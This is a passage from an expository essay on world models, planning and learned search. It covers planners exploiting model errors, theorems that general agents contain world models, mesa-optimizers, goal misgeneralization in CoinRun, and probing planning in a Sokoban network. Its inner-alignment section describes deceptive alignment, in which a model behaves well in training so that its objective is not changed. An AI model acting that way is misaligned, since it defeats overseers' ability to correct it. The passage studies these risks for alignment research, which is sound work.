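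The network that represented ellipses made better long-range predictions. But a planner steering a spacecraft would probably do better with a model of forces, because firing the engine changes the ellipse, while a model of forces only needs the thrust added. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites a similar finding that, for agents in simulated environments, how faithfully a model responds to actions predicts success far better than how accurate its pixels are.

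### Repairs

Replanning, the correction built into model-predictive control, helped a great deal on the Wall task. Tian and colleagues reached 88 percent success there by stopping each search after ten rounds and letting the agent plan a second time. On the cube task, replanning raised success only from 64 to 70 percent. Replanning can't undo irreversible damage, such as a broken cup, or remove an error that the model repeats in every plan.

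Another approach is to penalise suspicious plans during the search. Engineers often train several models and lower a plan's score where their predictions disagree, because separately trained models tend to differ most where data was scarce. Tian and colleagues compared this with their own check. They trained a small network to infer how much movement occurred between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match that movement.

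| 30-round search on Wall, without replanning | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Penalty for actions that don't match the predicted movement | 76% |
| Model trained further on corrected data | 82% |

The matching check added only 0.2 percent to the planning time. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, which may be why it did worse on a task with faulty training data.

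A planner can also work at a more abstract level. Someone travelling from Paris to Tokyo plans in trains and flights, and doesn't need to predict each footstep. If ten stages replace 100 steps, and the model predicts each stage correctly with probability 0.99, it gets all ten right about 90 percent of the time. Zhu notes that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, so it can also leave out most details. The hard part is finding stages that lead to the goal and that the system can carry out.

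Training the model on the planner's own plans directly targets the errors the planner exploits. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a planner that repeatedly adjusts a single plan in whatever direction lowers the predicted distance from the goal, which makes it especially prone to exploiting the model's errors. They ran plans in a simulator and trained the model on what happened. This helped on only one of three tasks, a maze, where success rose from 68 to 88 percent. Adversarial training worked better. They slightly altered training examples to make the model's error as large as possible, then trained the model to predict correctly anyway. This improved planning on all six simulated tasks, and the training needed no simulator.

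MuZero and DreamerV3 get a version of this correction as they learn, because they keep collecting new data with their own improving policies. If a policy exploits an error in the model, the next batch of experience will probably expose it. A predictor trained once on a fixed collection of text or video doesn't get this correction. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that improvements have to come from how the model learns, because the simulation lemma's dependence on horizon and error is already tight.

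### When even a perfect model fails

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced a learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Their planner simulated five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the scene closest to a target. With the simulator, it succeeded 92 percent of the time when the target was five steps away and 41 percent when it was twenty steps away. The learned model did almost as well at twenty steps, with 40 percent, and making its predictor 81 times larger didn't extend its useful range. Planning failed at longer distances because the planner scored actions by how close they brought the scene to the target, and, as with V-JEPA 2's goal photographs, a good action doesn't always bring it closer.

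For distant goals, a single plan from the learned model succeeded in 23 percent of attempts. Replanning raised this to 30 percent, and simulating all the way to the goal raised it to 47 percent. The most effective change, supplying nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration, raised it to 76 percent but also relied most on outside knowledge.

In a small two-room environment, Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that the world model with the most accurate one-step predictions reached only 26 percent of distant goals, while the least accurate reached 80 percent. The planner minimised the distance between encodings, and in the accurate model that distance stopped growing, and eventually shrank, as the agent moved further from the goal. Singh replaced this distance with an estimate of how many steps separated two images, learned from the existing recordings. Success rose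 to 98 percent with the same world model. With a less accurate model, the new objective achieved only 34 percent, because the model's predicted encodings drifted away from the real ones on which the estimate had mostly been trained. These results come from one toy environment with a single training run per model, but they suggest that accuracy improves planning only once the objective is sound.

An accurate model comes closest to being enough when the goal is near, mistakes are recoverable and the planner stays close to familiar actions. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried a planner of that kind, in which a robot policy already trained on the tasks proposed eight actions at a time and the world model was used only to choose among them. Success rose from 65 to 77 percent. With so few candidates, all of them sensible, the search had little chance to exploit the model's errors, but most of the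 planner's competence came from the trained policy. Fixing long plans that go well beyond the training data means gathering new experience, finding good subgoals or learning a better objective, and training a network only to predict does not automatically provide these.

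## Does competent pursuit of many goals require a world model?

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, anyone who can query it can work out an accurate model of its environment from its choices. Planning on a flawed model goes wrong so easily that an agent might do better without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and reacting. Engineers have since used model-free methods to train agents that handle a wide range of tasks, but the proof applies to those agents too if they are competent at enough goals.

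The claim that competent pursuit of many goals requires a world model is the converse of the main argument, that a world model makes an agent feasible. People often confuse the two. Even if every competent agent has a world model, a system with a world model may not be close to being an agent, just as someone who can read a map may not be close to being a pilot.

### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking a particular action in a particular state leads to a given next state with a fixed probability, P. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can always recover from a mistake. Real environments often violate this last assumption. For example, a robot may be unable to restore a cup it has broken.

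A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching a certain state and then moving to another in the next step. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues require only that the agent be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained. They call δ the failure rate, but it is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would succeed 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30 percent of the time.

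For n greater than 1, the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.3 and the agent can handle goals up to depth 101. The error is then at most about 0.065 if the agent is perfect, and about 0.092 if δ is 0.5. The error would also be at most about 0.065 for an agent with only 1 percent of the best possible success rate, if it kept up that rate to a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that pursues very long goals badly must have learned a lot about its environment.

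### How a choice reveals a probability

In the proof, the agent bets on how often an action will have a given outcome. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent has to pull the lever 50 times, coming back to it after each try. It can aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times, and its first action has to show which it chose. Each try involves two sub-goals, one for pulling the lever and one for what the door does, and the first action adds another, so the goal has a depth of 101.

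| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A perfect agent picks the more likely side, so as k rises it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 15. Dividing 15 by the 50 tries gives 0.3, the right answer. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely side, but only when that side is at least half as likely as the other. This holds only at k = 14 and k = 15, so the agent first switches at 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate falls between 0.28 and 0.32. The general bound is looser because it has to hold for every combination of P, n and δ.

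This method can miss rare events. If an action causes a spill one time in a thousand, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be fully competent at goals of that depth while treating the spill as impossible. Richens and colleagues propose, as one use of their result, extracting a model from a capable agent to check whether the agent's plans are safe. This use is limited because safety checks are often meant to detect rare accidents.

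### Why the goals have to be long and varied

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes needs no such model. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state. It will pull the lever instead of pushing the door whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices put no limit on any single transition probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect, whatever that effect was. Repeated tries make it possible to measure a probability instead of only comparing it with another action's.

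Pursuing a single distant goal is not enough to require a world model either, because a policy for one goal can be a list with one action for each state. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that list holds about 46 bits of information, while the world has 2,000 transition probabilities.

This helps explain how the taxi network in the previous section could find shortest routes even though its map of Manhattan was incoherent. The network was competent at only one kind of goal, and only from the positions it usually reached. The theorem requires competence at odd goals too, such as making the same turn 50 times.

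### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, gathered by acting at random, and then queried them with goals of various depths. At every level of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, with goals up to depth 50, the method recovered probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Good average performance therefore seems to be enough for the method to work, at least in a small world.

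However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The recovery method had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that the method can reconstruct a model from an agent's choices alone. The experiment is not evidence that model-free training produces a model, and the paper relies on its proof for that claim.

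### Randomised agents, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem applies only to agents that never randomise and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

Randomising lets an agent hide some of what it knows, or succeed while knowing less. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two sides of every bet has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The new theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its guarantee is weaker than the one for agents that don't randomise. With P = 0.3, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.4, the error could be as large as 0.17, compared with 0.084 without randomising.

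The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and there is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually get back to the lever. It doesn't need to know where it is, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. Its only real decision is which side of the bet to take. As Cifuentes points out, if every state looked the same and the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The theorem therefore offers little guidance about real agents, which have limited senses and time.

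Cifuentes's third result matters more because it requires less of the agent. A goal such as "at most 15 openings in 50 tries" covers trillions of alternatives, since a door could open exactly 15 times in more than two trillion different orders. The new proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as the door opening on the first try or staying shut several times in a row. With P = 0.3, a perfect agent would bet on three failures in a row (0.343) over one success (0.3), but on one success over four failures in a row (0.240). From those two choices alone, the questioner can infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. As goals get deeper, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n ÷ n, faster than the 1 ÷ √n of the original bound. An agent is more likely to be competent at goals this simple, but it still has to be competent at them for every transition the questioner wants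 to measure.

### Adapting to a changed world

An agent can also be general in that it copes with changes in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this kind of generality requires a causal model, one that represents what causes what.

Suppose an agent predicts storms from a barometer. In ordinary weather records, low readings go with storms. If someone tampers with the barometer, the agent should ignore it. If storms become more common, the agent should predict more of them from the same reading. To adjust correctly to every such change, the agent has to know that storms affect barometers and not the reverse. Weather records alone generally can't show which way the influence runs, because the same correlations would fit either direction.

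This proof also uses the points at which the agent switches decisions, which Richens and Everitt find by mixing different changes to the environment in varying proportions. For almost all decision tasks of the type they study, the decisions of an agent that always chooses optimally after such changes reveal the complete causal structure that determines its success, including the probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected.

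This proof covers only tasks such as classification, in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the facts that determine whether it was right, so it leaves out most planning. Richens and colleagues combine it with their own theorem to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two things always change together within a single step, a planner needs only the probability of each combination. It needs to know which one causes the other only when something interferes with one of them.

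### The good regulator theorem

The claim that control requires a model goes back at least to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator, but the theorem shows much less than that.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. They call regulation successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means that they vary as little as possible. A regulator isn't optimal if it alternates between two responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes, because it could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common.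 If several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state. They call this a model because the responses are a function of the system's states.

Richens and colleagues point out that, by that definition, a regulator that does the same thing in every state is a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that in the proof, the regulator sees the state directly and so has nothing to reconstruct. One commenter on Wentworth's piece imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing guarantees the same outcome every day, so it counts as good. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping outcomes regular. That is a fair reading of Conant and Ashby's definition, but it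 gives the theorem little bearing on agents that pursue goals.

Wentworth also repaired the theorem by adding a memory and a variety of tasks. Suppose you read a witness statement once and keep only brief notes, and tomorrow someone will ask you one question from a long list. If any two different views of the case would call for different answers to at least one question, then the shortest notes that guarantee the best possible answers must record exactly how probable the statement makes each version of events. Those notes are a real model of the case, but they describe only its state, not how actions would change it. The proof also requires the notes to be as short as possible.

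*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) changed the meaning of "model" instead. It proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which update consistently with what it senses. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and it may be trivial. A doorstop has a model in this sense, consisting of one belief that never changes. Richens and colleagues require the agent to succeed at many different goals, which is the main reason their theorem is stronger than Conant and Ashby's. A doorstop would fail their test because it can't shut the door on request.

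### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the result under an earlier title, *General agents need world models*, but "contain", which replaced "need" in the later title, describes the result better.

If a table listed the right action for every goal and every situation, someone could recover all the transition probabilities from it, but an agent could act from the table without predicting anything. No real agent could work this way, because the number of possible goals grows far too fast with depth. A trained network has to compute its choices from something more compact, and a world model is the obvious candidate. This storage limit is a good reason to expect general agents to use their world models, but it is not part of the proof.

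An agent may also have an excellent model but plan badly with it. It then fails the competence test, so the theorem doesn't apply. Probing its activations might still reveal the model.

The theorem matters to the main argument because it implies that developers can't avoid capable world models by using model-free training. If they train an agent this way until it can pursue many long goals, the agent will contain the information that a search would need, even though nobody gave it a model or a search.

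The theorem does not turn predictors into agents. Richens and colleagues describe how it fits with two older lines of research, using a triangle of goal, policy and world model:

- A world model and a goal determine a policy, which is planning.
- A policy and a world model reveal a goal. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and it usually takes observations from several environments to pin the goal down.
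- A policy and its goals reveal a world model, which is the new theorem.

A trained predictor supplies only the world model, which determines neither a goal nor a policy, as in the warehouse example. Even the agents in the theorem have no goals of their own and pursue whatever goal someone gives them. To apply the theorem to a predictor, one would first have to show that the predictor competently pursues goals, which is what the main argument is meant to establish.

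## Why would training produce a search inside the network?

RAP and V-JEPA 2 plan because engineers wrote a search program around a trained predictor. Training might also produce a search inside the network without anyone intending it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. Programmers write the base objective, which is the standard that training uses. The standard that the network's own search uses is the mesa-objective, which is whatever training left in the network because it led to good results.

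TreeQN, a reinforcement learning network, shows what a mesa-optimizer might look like. It predicts the results of several actions and searches the resulting tree as part of its own computation, so the term "mesa-optimizer" doesn't imply a second agent inside the network. TreeQN's designers built in this search, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network without built-in search could learn to do something similar. A network can instead rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that lead from a situation to a response without comparing outcomes.

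Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which produced both plants and people. Plants respond in fixed ways that worked for their ancestors, while people can plan for situations that no ancestor ever met. The researchers ask what would push training towards fixed responses or towards planning.

### Why search might pay

Tuning heuristics takes training effort, which has to cover every kind of situation the network will meet. A search can work out a response when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training has P bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The network faces N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. If training spends f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits each time it runs, and spends the rest on tuning, each situation gets

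(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 bits, and suppose that building a search takes 5,000 of them and adds 20 bits in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 520 bits with the search and 1,000 without it. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 25 bits with the search and 10 without it. The two options are equal at 250 kinds. The calculation assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which favours search, because in practice one heuristic often works in many similar situations.

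Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training could produce a search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can compress a complicated policy into a very short description. For example, a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that could solve any maze after training on only one.

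Another of their reasons applies particularly to language models. People pursuing goals wrote much of the text these models predict, and a network that can model such people might reuse the same machinery to choose its own outputs. Whether a pure predictor could develop an inner optimizer this way is a separate dispute.

### What a world model adds

A network can search over consequences only if it can predict them. Learning a world model just to run a search would take a lot of training, but a network trained to predict has already learned one. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes general-purpose search as a principled way of drawing on the knowledge in a world model, and offers a guess that the search procedure is fairly simple.

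A sum shows how much difference this could make. All the numbers are invented, and the unit is bits of description:

- a heuristic for one task, learned from scratch: 2,000
- a heuristic for one task that uses a world model: 200
- the world model: 100,000
- a search procedure: 5,000
- one task's objective, for the search to use: 100

| Tasks | Heuristics from scratch | World model and heuristics that use it | World model and search |
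|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 102,000 | 106,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 115,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 205,000 |

If the network has to learn the world model just for the search, the search is shorter than heuristics built from scratch only when there are at least 56 tasks. If the network has already learned the model for prediction, three tasks are enough.

But heuristics can use the world model too, so it shortens them as well as the search. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* points out that a rule as simple as "if you see bright light, close your eyes" can produce very complex behaviour when its trigger is an abstract concept in the world model. In the calculation above, a heuristic that uses the model takes 200 bits instead of 2,000, so the search takes fewer bits overall only when there are more than 50 tasks, even though the model is already there.

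A language model handles far more than 50 kinds of task, so by these numbers search would easily be the shorter program. But the calculation compares only program length, so it has little bearing on real training unless training favors short programs even when they run slowly.

### Does training look for short programs?

There is good evidence that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights in small steps, favours solutions that are simple in some sense, although it doesn't measure the length of the program that the weights implement.

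Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Besides the digit's shape, each image contained two clues that might not hold up elsewhere, a colour and a watermark. The colour was easy to use but unreliable, while the watermarks were informative but had to be memorised one by one. The researchers predicted that a network would choose the solution with the lowest total cost:

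description length of the solution + number of examples × average extra bits needed to encode each answer

This theory predicts that a network will learn a simple shortcut when examples are scarce, and a more complicated solution once there are enough examples to justify the added complexity. The networks in the experiments behaved as predicted. This supports the compression argument, but "simple" in these experiments means easy for that kind of network to learn. A search may be short as a computer program and still be hard for a network to learn.

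*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) deals more directly with programs in the ordinary sense. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Developers usually train networks with a penalty on large weights. Musat proved that, for networks that can run the same layer in a loop, the smallest total weight needed to compute a function grows in proportion to K ÷ log₂ K. The best possible solution under such a penalty is therefore close to the shortest program. However, the theorem doesn't cover how training proceeds, so gradient descent may not find that solution. Musat also found that, in the cases the paper settles, choosing the weights of a very large looped network at random doesn't favour short programs that work. This weakens the suggestion that training tends to find short programs because they take up more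 of the space of possible weights.

Most language models are transformers, which have no such loop within a single prediction. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay, points out that information in a transformer passes through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. If a search needs to evaluate outcomes at ten different layers, the network has to learn the evaluation ten times. Suppose the search in the earlier calculation therefore takes 50,000 bits instead of 5,000. It would then need more than 500 tasks, instead of 50, to beat heuristics that use the world model.

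Hubinger and colleagues expected networks with a memory to be better candidates for learning to search, because they can save intermediate results and build on them. The network most often offered as a mesa-optimizer, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, has such a memory. A language model that writes out its reasoning also gets a loop, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Musat notes that this allows a transformer, in principle, to run any program.

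Gradient descent must also be able to reach a search through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimization algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. But a network that can judge how good a situation is might still gain something from comparing two actions, and then a little more from comparing three. Whether such a path exists probably depends on the task and the architecture, and the compression argument doesn't show that one does.

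### Search is slow

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, another essay from 2022, argues that the compression argument leaves out running time. The shortest program that solves a problem may take longer than the age of the universe to run, but a network has a fixed budget of computation and memory. The essay's example is a network with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the weights to give the best answers within that budget. Any computation used to compare plans is unavailable for a better heuristic, and training gives little or no reward for a shorter program.

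Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers. Developers also often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours optimizing during training rather than at run time. But they think games such as chess might still require something like an internal tree search. Engineers can also supply a search themselves, as in MuZero, which reduces the benefit of learning one inside the network.

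John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, replies that critics picture the crudest kind of search. A planner can find a route through a maze without trying every path. It can temporarily ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which paths to explore. This trick works for any destination, and similar ones work on many other problems. Wentworth counts any general method that takes in an objective and returns a good solution as search, while the 2022 essay reserves the word for methods that compare many candidates.

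The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The essay accepts that gradient descent may produce goal-directed control, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the present state and a desired one, as a thermostat does. It also accepts that search may work better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Wentworth doesn't expect networks to list and score huge numbers of plans. A large network would most plausibly rely on heuristics in familiar situations and on some comparison of alternatives in unfamiliar ones.

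### Inner alignment

If training does produce a search, an excellent world model determines which outcomes the network can foresee, but the search could rank those outcomes by many different objectives. Inner alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is the problem of making the search's objective (the mesa-objective) match the objective used in training (the base objective). Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

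Rewarding good behaviour can't by itself solve the inner alignment problem, because several objectives may lead to the same behaviour. In an example from "Risks from Learned Optimization", an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose objective is to reach doors and one whose objective is to reach red things behave identically in these mazes and earn the same reward. They would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

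Training may even favour the wrong objective if it is easier to pursue and usually goes along with reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child whose only goal is to spread its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply wants to avoid pain doesn't need to work this out.

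A better world model does not necessarily lead to better behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the floor well as long as it mistakenly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, but stops once it learns that the dirt still exists. A model that understands it is being trained could also behave well so that training does not change its objective. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) discusses this possibility under the name deceptive alignment.

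### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that learned the wrong objective. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. It got a reward only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

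In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. This is easy to miss in a simple score, because an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a repeat of the test, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50 percent. The difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava more skilfully.

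More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. These fixes were easy because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. With a general-purpose system, developers may not know which features of the training data happened to coincide with reward.

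The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some had one goal throughout, and others trained on two goals in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences learned in the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

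None of these agents has to be a mesa-optimizer. A rule such as "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" explains the CoinRun behaviour without any comparison of outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve its behavioural objective, though the system may not represent this goal internally. The experiments show that training can give a system unintended but orderly behavioural objectives, but they are weaker evidence about what an internal search would optimize for.

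### Is there one objective to find?

A mesa-optimizer is described as having two distinct parts, a search and an objective. People don't obviously fit this description. They can plan, but they often don't know what they ultimately want, and their goals can change. Someone who set out to raise a family may later decide to devote their life to public service.

Langosco and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Their agent had one component that chose actions and another, called the critic, that estimated future reward during training. In CoinRun, the action-choosing component had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location, so either moving right or reaching that location could have been taken as the agent's objective.

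In an earlier remark quoted in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Wentworth argued that more capable systems are probably not loose collections of habits, each triggered by its own situation, because a search with a simple objective is so much more compact. The argument assumes that training tends to produce short programs, which the evidence only partly supports. Even a compact system might generate different objectives in different situations instead of storing a single one. *Searching for Search* adds that a learned search may never represent a complete plan. A chess player, for example, can look for threats to deal with before considering any particular sequence of moves. If a network worked this way, a researcher looking inside it for a list of candidate plans would not find one.

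### Retargeting the search

If a capable network did contain a clean search with a replaceable objective, that would be good news for alignment. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes a procedure that would exploit it:

1. Find the network's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process and the place where it receives its target.
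3. Connect the two, so that the search pursues that concept.

Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also assumes that the network's concepts resemble human ones and that its search can accept a new target.

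Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts the assumption about search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its competence lies in whatever proposes those plans, and changing the target would not change the proposals. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal changed from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but its methods for recognising winning positions would be of little use. The warehouse robot's value function, learned for delivery alone, would likewise be of little use for a different goal.

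Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, almost any long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A good problem solver also has to set itself subproblems, so its search must be able to accept new targets. People do this constantly. One of Wentworth's colleagues had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad by Christmas. To retarget such a system, developers would change only the top-level goal and leave the search free to set its own subgoals.

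Shah accepted that a trained network could be built this way and that the earlier objection did not clearly apply to it, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part. The flexibility Wentworth describes does not prove that a network uses search, because a network might follow many different instructions using heuristics that take the instruction as an input. Even if nobody could retarget the search, finding it and reading its objective would be useful. Another commenter suggested that developers could check the objective early in training and, if it was wrong, start again with different training.

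## Have game-playing networks learned to search internally?

The most detailed evidence on whether training can produce internal search comes from two networks, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one that plays chess. Researchers studied each network without an external search program. Strong play alone doesn't show that a network searches, because it might play well using a large collection of heuristics.

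### What would count as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part test for planning that doesn't require an explicit world model. Under this test, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

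To find out whether a network represents a plan, researchers train probes on its activations to predict what the agent will do later in the game, and compare them with similar probes trained only on the raw board. As with Othello-GPT, they then test whether the network uses the information the probes decode, by editing the activations to represent a different plan and checking whether the agent follows it.

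Evaluation is the hardest part to test, because a network that drops a bad plan may have predicted where it leads or may have a rule of thumb against plans that look like it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also distinguish having a plan from searching for one by comparing several. A driver who follows a memorised route, for example, has a plan but doesn't search.

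### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and tries to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. During training, the agent receives 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 points for each step.

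Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network in 2019. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory lasts from one move to the next and is laid out as a grid that matches the board. Training is model-free, so the network isn't given a world model or a search procedure. It has about 1.3 million weights, roughly 1 percent as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model.

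The network behaves as if it plans. It outperforms MuZero at Sokoban and solves more levels when given extra time before its first move. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps of computation raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. The network also learned to gain time by itself. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Making it wait for six steps first eliminated about 75 percent of this early circling. When the researchers trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, those versions replaced much of the circling with standing still.

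### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and in which direction the agent will later push a box off it, and whether and from which side the agent will later step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer and had 160 adjustable weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

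The routes also changed while the network was computing. In some levels, the probes showed an obvious but impossible route, followed by a longer one that worked. In others, the network reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, the plan the probes read from its activations became better at predicting its later actions. This fits an agent that evaluates and improves its plans, but most of the evidence for evaluation is selected examples.

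The evidence that the plans affect behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short route. They then edited the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and its first move as being onto the long route. Editing the last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8 percent of levels, and made it push a box along the long route in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar size produced these results in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of levels.

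These levels were all variants of 50 simple handmade ones. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test by trying to redirect single pushes on standard difficult levels. Their edits sent the box in a chosen new direction 49.3 percent of the time. The edits seemed to fail when the new direction would obviously trap the box, so the researchers also checked whether at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and one did 82.5 percent of the time. Their probe could predict more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

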